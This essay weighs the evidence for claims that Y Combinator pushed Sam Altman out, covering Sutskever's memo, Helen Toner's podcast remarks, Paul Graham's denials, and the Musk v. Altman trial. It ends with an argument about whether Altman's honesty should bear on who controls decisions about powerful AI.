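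Near the start of his memo to the directors, Sutskever wrote that "Sam was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors" and listed "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". He had heard this only from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive.

The claim is only as reliable as Lightcap's knowledge of YC. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the passage with Sutskever but did not ask how Lightcap knew this. Lightcap would be a valuable witness if he had heard it from Livingston or Altman, but if he was repeating what people at YC were saying, the claim passed through more people than it appears to have.

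Murati may have repeated Lightcap accurately, but she had her own troubles with Altman. One section of the memo is about "subtle retaliation" against her for criticising him. She could easily have remembered best the parts of Lightcap's story that matched her own experience. The words "for similar behaviors" turn an old story about YC into a reason to fire Altman from OpenAI, and it is unclear whether that was Lightcap's view, Murati's or Sutskever's.

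Sutskever did nothing to check the story. He never spoke to Lightcap about it, and he testified that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. On the same page he wrote that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. That claim also came from Murati, and it didn't occur to him to ask Brockman about it. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, so he was not inclined to doubt the story.

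The directors received the claim in writing, so it could not change again before it reached them. The memo also mentioned Murati's conversation with Lightcap, so they could see that the information was secondhand and knew whom they could ask. Sutskever did not recall discussing with them whether to talk to the people he had named. The directors had reason to be cautious, since calling any executive might have alerted Altman, but the claim remained as unchecked as when Murati passed it on.

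Later in the deposition, Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed putting GPT-4 Turbo through an internal safety review, another subject of the memo. Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He said such knowledge can be very useful, but it is "an invitation for further investigation". His remark was about the safety review, but it applies equally to the YC passage.

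Eddy was working for OpenAI and wanted the memo to look careless. Sutskever still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little reason to resist. But people don't usually invent admissions as embarrassing as having helped remove a chief executive without making a phone call.

Sutskever wrote the memo before the Post's article came out, so unlike the later accounts, it can't have drawn on that article. People near the top of OpenAI already believed that YC had forced Altman out. But Lightcap and the people who spoke to the Post may have heard this from the same partners, so they aren't necessarily separate sources.

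### Toner's claim that YC fired him

Toner, an AI policy expert, made the claim publicly on 28 May 2024, in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. Most of what she said about Altman concerned his conduct at OpenAI. She accused him of withholding information from the board for years and "in some cases outright lying" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She then said that this was not new, claiming that YC had fired him, that the firing had been hushed up, and that the managers of Loopt, his first company, had twice asked its board to fire him.

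She had joined OpenAI's board in 2021, two years after Altman left YC, so she knew about his exit only from others. She was also one of the three people who received Sutskever's memo. If she got the claim from it, her interview repeated Lightcap's story, and she and Sutskever do not count as two separate sources. She may equally have relied on newspapers or on people she knew.

Graham published his denial two days later. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* pointed out that it was then the only direct contradiction of anything Toner had said. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's new board, didn't dispute her facts. He replied that an independent review had found that the old board had not fired Altman over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that more than 95% of employees had wanted him back. Toner had attended the board meetings she described, and nobody contradicted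 her account of them. By also bringing up YC, she gave Altman's defenders a claim that Graham, who knew much more about it, could deny.

People then argued online about whether her claim was false or was fair given the evidence available in May 2024. Her defenders had a decent case. The Journal had reported that YC's leaders asked Altman to resign, and Graham's only recorded objection to "fired" was weak: Altman had agreed immediately. Graham had not yet said publicly that Altman could have kept YC by giving up OpenAI.

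The case against her is that Graham had already rejected the word, and that reporters may have left out parts of what he told them. Even the Journal's wording, read strictly, describes a request. She had good grounds to believe that Altman was forced out, but not to present it as established fact, especially while accusing someone else of misleading people. "Reportedly pushed out" would have worked nearly as well. "Hushed up" was better supported, because YC had announced a chairmanship its partners never approved and then deleted the announcement.

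### Musk v. Altman

The New Yorker's investigation revived the YC story in April 2026, the month Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Altman (2026) called the article "incendiary" in a blog post on 10 April, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house.

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's purpose as a nonprofit and wanted the court to remove Altman from the company's leadership, so his lawyers had good reason to attack Altman's character. Toner testified by video that the old board had acted on "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Sutskever appeared on 11 May and confirmed that he had written the memo.

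Altman took the stand the next day. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, began cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. When Molo asked whether he didn't know, Altman changed his answer to yes, according to Futurism. Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

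The Mendocino Voice gave his first answer as "I think so". The difference doesn't matter, but these reporters covered the same hearing and wrote about it within days, and their quotes still differed. The exact wording of a private conversation from 2018 or 2019 that reached print through two or three people deserves little weight.

Molo went through the witnesses who had called Altman dishonest and then turned to the New Yorker article, which he said "basically calls you dishonest". OpenAI's lawyers objected. Lopatto (2026), who was live-blogging the trial, wrote that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wanted Molo to move on from the people who had called Altman a liar, and that this questioning had lasted more than ten minutes. Tech Brew also reported that the judge quickly ended it. She seems to have heard enough on the subject, which is not evidence of whether the article was accurate.

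A magazine article based on unnamed sources is hard to use as evidence in court. If a lawyer offers it to prove that Altman lied, it is hearsay, meaning a repetition of what somebody else said, put forward as true. American courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't question the person who originally said it. The YC passage in Sutskever's memo contains several layers of hearsay. A lawyer could still use the passage to show what the directors had been told before they fired Altman, because that doesn't depend on whether the story was true.

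It is unclear whether the jury ever heard about the YC exit. Lawyers had evidently raised it earlier, since Altman denied in depositions that YC had fired him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* mentions "older criticism from his career as a tech executive and investor", which could include YC or refer only to Loopt. *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*, by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, lists the main subjects of the cross-examination as the OpenAI directors' accusations, Altman's investments and his 2023 dismissal. If the jurors received the whole memo as an exhibit, they could have read the passage. YC did come up at trial as an investor, in connection with Altman's indirect stake in OpenAI.

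The verdict did not resolve any of this. On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to WMOT (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

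Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the jurors never decided whether Altman had broken his promises to Musk, so his supporters can't fairly claim that a jury found him honest. His critics did get several of his former colleagues to testify under oath that he was untruthful, which is stronger evidence than most of what has been published about YC.

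### From YC to the control of powerful AI

Altman's critics rarely spell out how an old quarrel at a startup investor bears on who should run an AI company. Put together, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. YC removed Altman.
2. It did so because he was dishonest.
3. He behaved the same way at OpenAI.
4. So he should not control decisions about very powerful AI.

Graham's account, that Altman only had to choose between two jobs, is the obvious reply to the claim that YC removed him. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this account does not contradict the New Yorker. He is partly right, since a parting that was "not entirely mutual" could have followed an ultimatum. But the magazine also reported that Graham had privately blamed the departure on the partners' mistrust, which Graham denies was the cause. The report and the denial can both be accurate only if Graham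 told colleagues something he now says is untrue.

A critic could drop the word "removed" and say only that Altman kept two incompatible jobs until someone made him choose. That claim is much easier to defend, since Graham more or less agrees with it. It is also much less damaging, because many ambitious people take on too much and have to be told to stop.

The claim about dishonesty is the weakest part of the argument. Most of the complaints that reporters collected were about Altman's absence and his side projects. Neglecting one job for another isn't deceit unless the person lies about it, and Altman's work at OpenAI was no secret. Even in the memo's YC passage, Sutskever described Altman as creating chaos, starting new projects and setting people against one another. The last of these often involves telling people different things, but Sutskever didn't say that it had at YC.

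Some evidence suggests that Altman was dishonest at YC. Graham has said that Altman wrongly assured him the partners were happy and was "either out of touch or lying". The Journal reported that Altman announced a chairmanship the partners had not approved. But the chairmanship was part of Altman's departure, so it can't have caused it, and Graham says he learned the assurance was false only after Altman resigned.

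Graham's denials don't clear Altman either, because denying that you removed someone is not the same as vouching for him. Gruber wrote in Daring Fireball that a plain statement from Graham that Altman is trustworthy "would carry tremendous weight". Graham's silence on this counts slightly against Altman, since YC's stake in OpenAI gave Graham a reason to praise Altman's honesty if he could do so sincerely. Graham could reply that he was correcting a false story about himself and that nobody owes a former colleague a character reference, but this is less convincing because the article he was answering asked in its headline whether Altman could be trusted.

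The evidence is far better for what happened at OpenAI, because Toner, McCauley and Murati described Altman's conduct from their own experience of working with him there. Altman's best reply is that each incident has an innocent explanation. Toner told her interviewer that he always had one ready, and that after years of this the directors could no longer believe him. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* takes her side, arguing that anyone can explain away a single incident but not a consistent series of them.

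Several incidents are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose there are five, each twice as likely if an executive is dishonest as if he is disorganised. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds that he is dishonest by 32. If all five come from one colleague who has misread him, they may be little stronger evidence than a single incident. The memo has this problem because Murati supplied most of its screenshots and much of its information. The problem is smaller for the wider case, since several people testified under oath about what they had seen.

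The YC story was meant to show that Altman had behaved the same way in a different place, with different witnesses. Because the directors heard it through Murati, like most of the other evidence, it did not independently support the pattern. It could even have biased them, since a director who has just read that Altman's last employer pushed him out "for similar behaviors" will be quicker to see a lie in his next muddled explanation. The people who testified about their own dealings with him at OpenAI don't need the YC story to support their accounts, and it is too uncertain to sustain the case against him if those accounts are wrong.

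Whether any of this should keep Altman away from decisions about powerful AI depends on how much proof is required. A court would need a great deal of proof before punishing him, but someone deciding who may release a dangerous technology can reasonably ask for less and treat serious doubt about a person's honesty as enough. The AI critic Gary Marcus takes this view. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asked readers whether they would want Altman to decide "unilaterally" whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack, and suggested that Altman's decisions might need outside review.

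But few people would want even an honest chief executive to make that decision alone. According to Hetzner, Toner and McCauley argued in the Economist in 2024 that no AI company can be relied on to govern itself under the pressure of profit. If they are right, the case for outside review is about as strong whoever runs OpenAI, and it depends little on why Altman left YC.

The case for replacing Altman depends on his character and on who would take over. Sutskever, who had once wanted him fired, sounded resigned about who that would be in his deposition. He expected that whoever ended up in charge of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) would almost certainly be good at handling power. He said it would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians", and that a saint would find it very hard to get the job, though it was worth trying.
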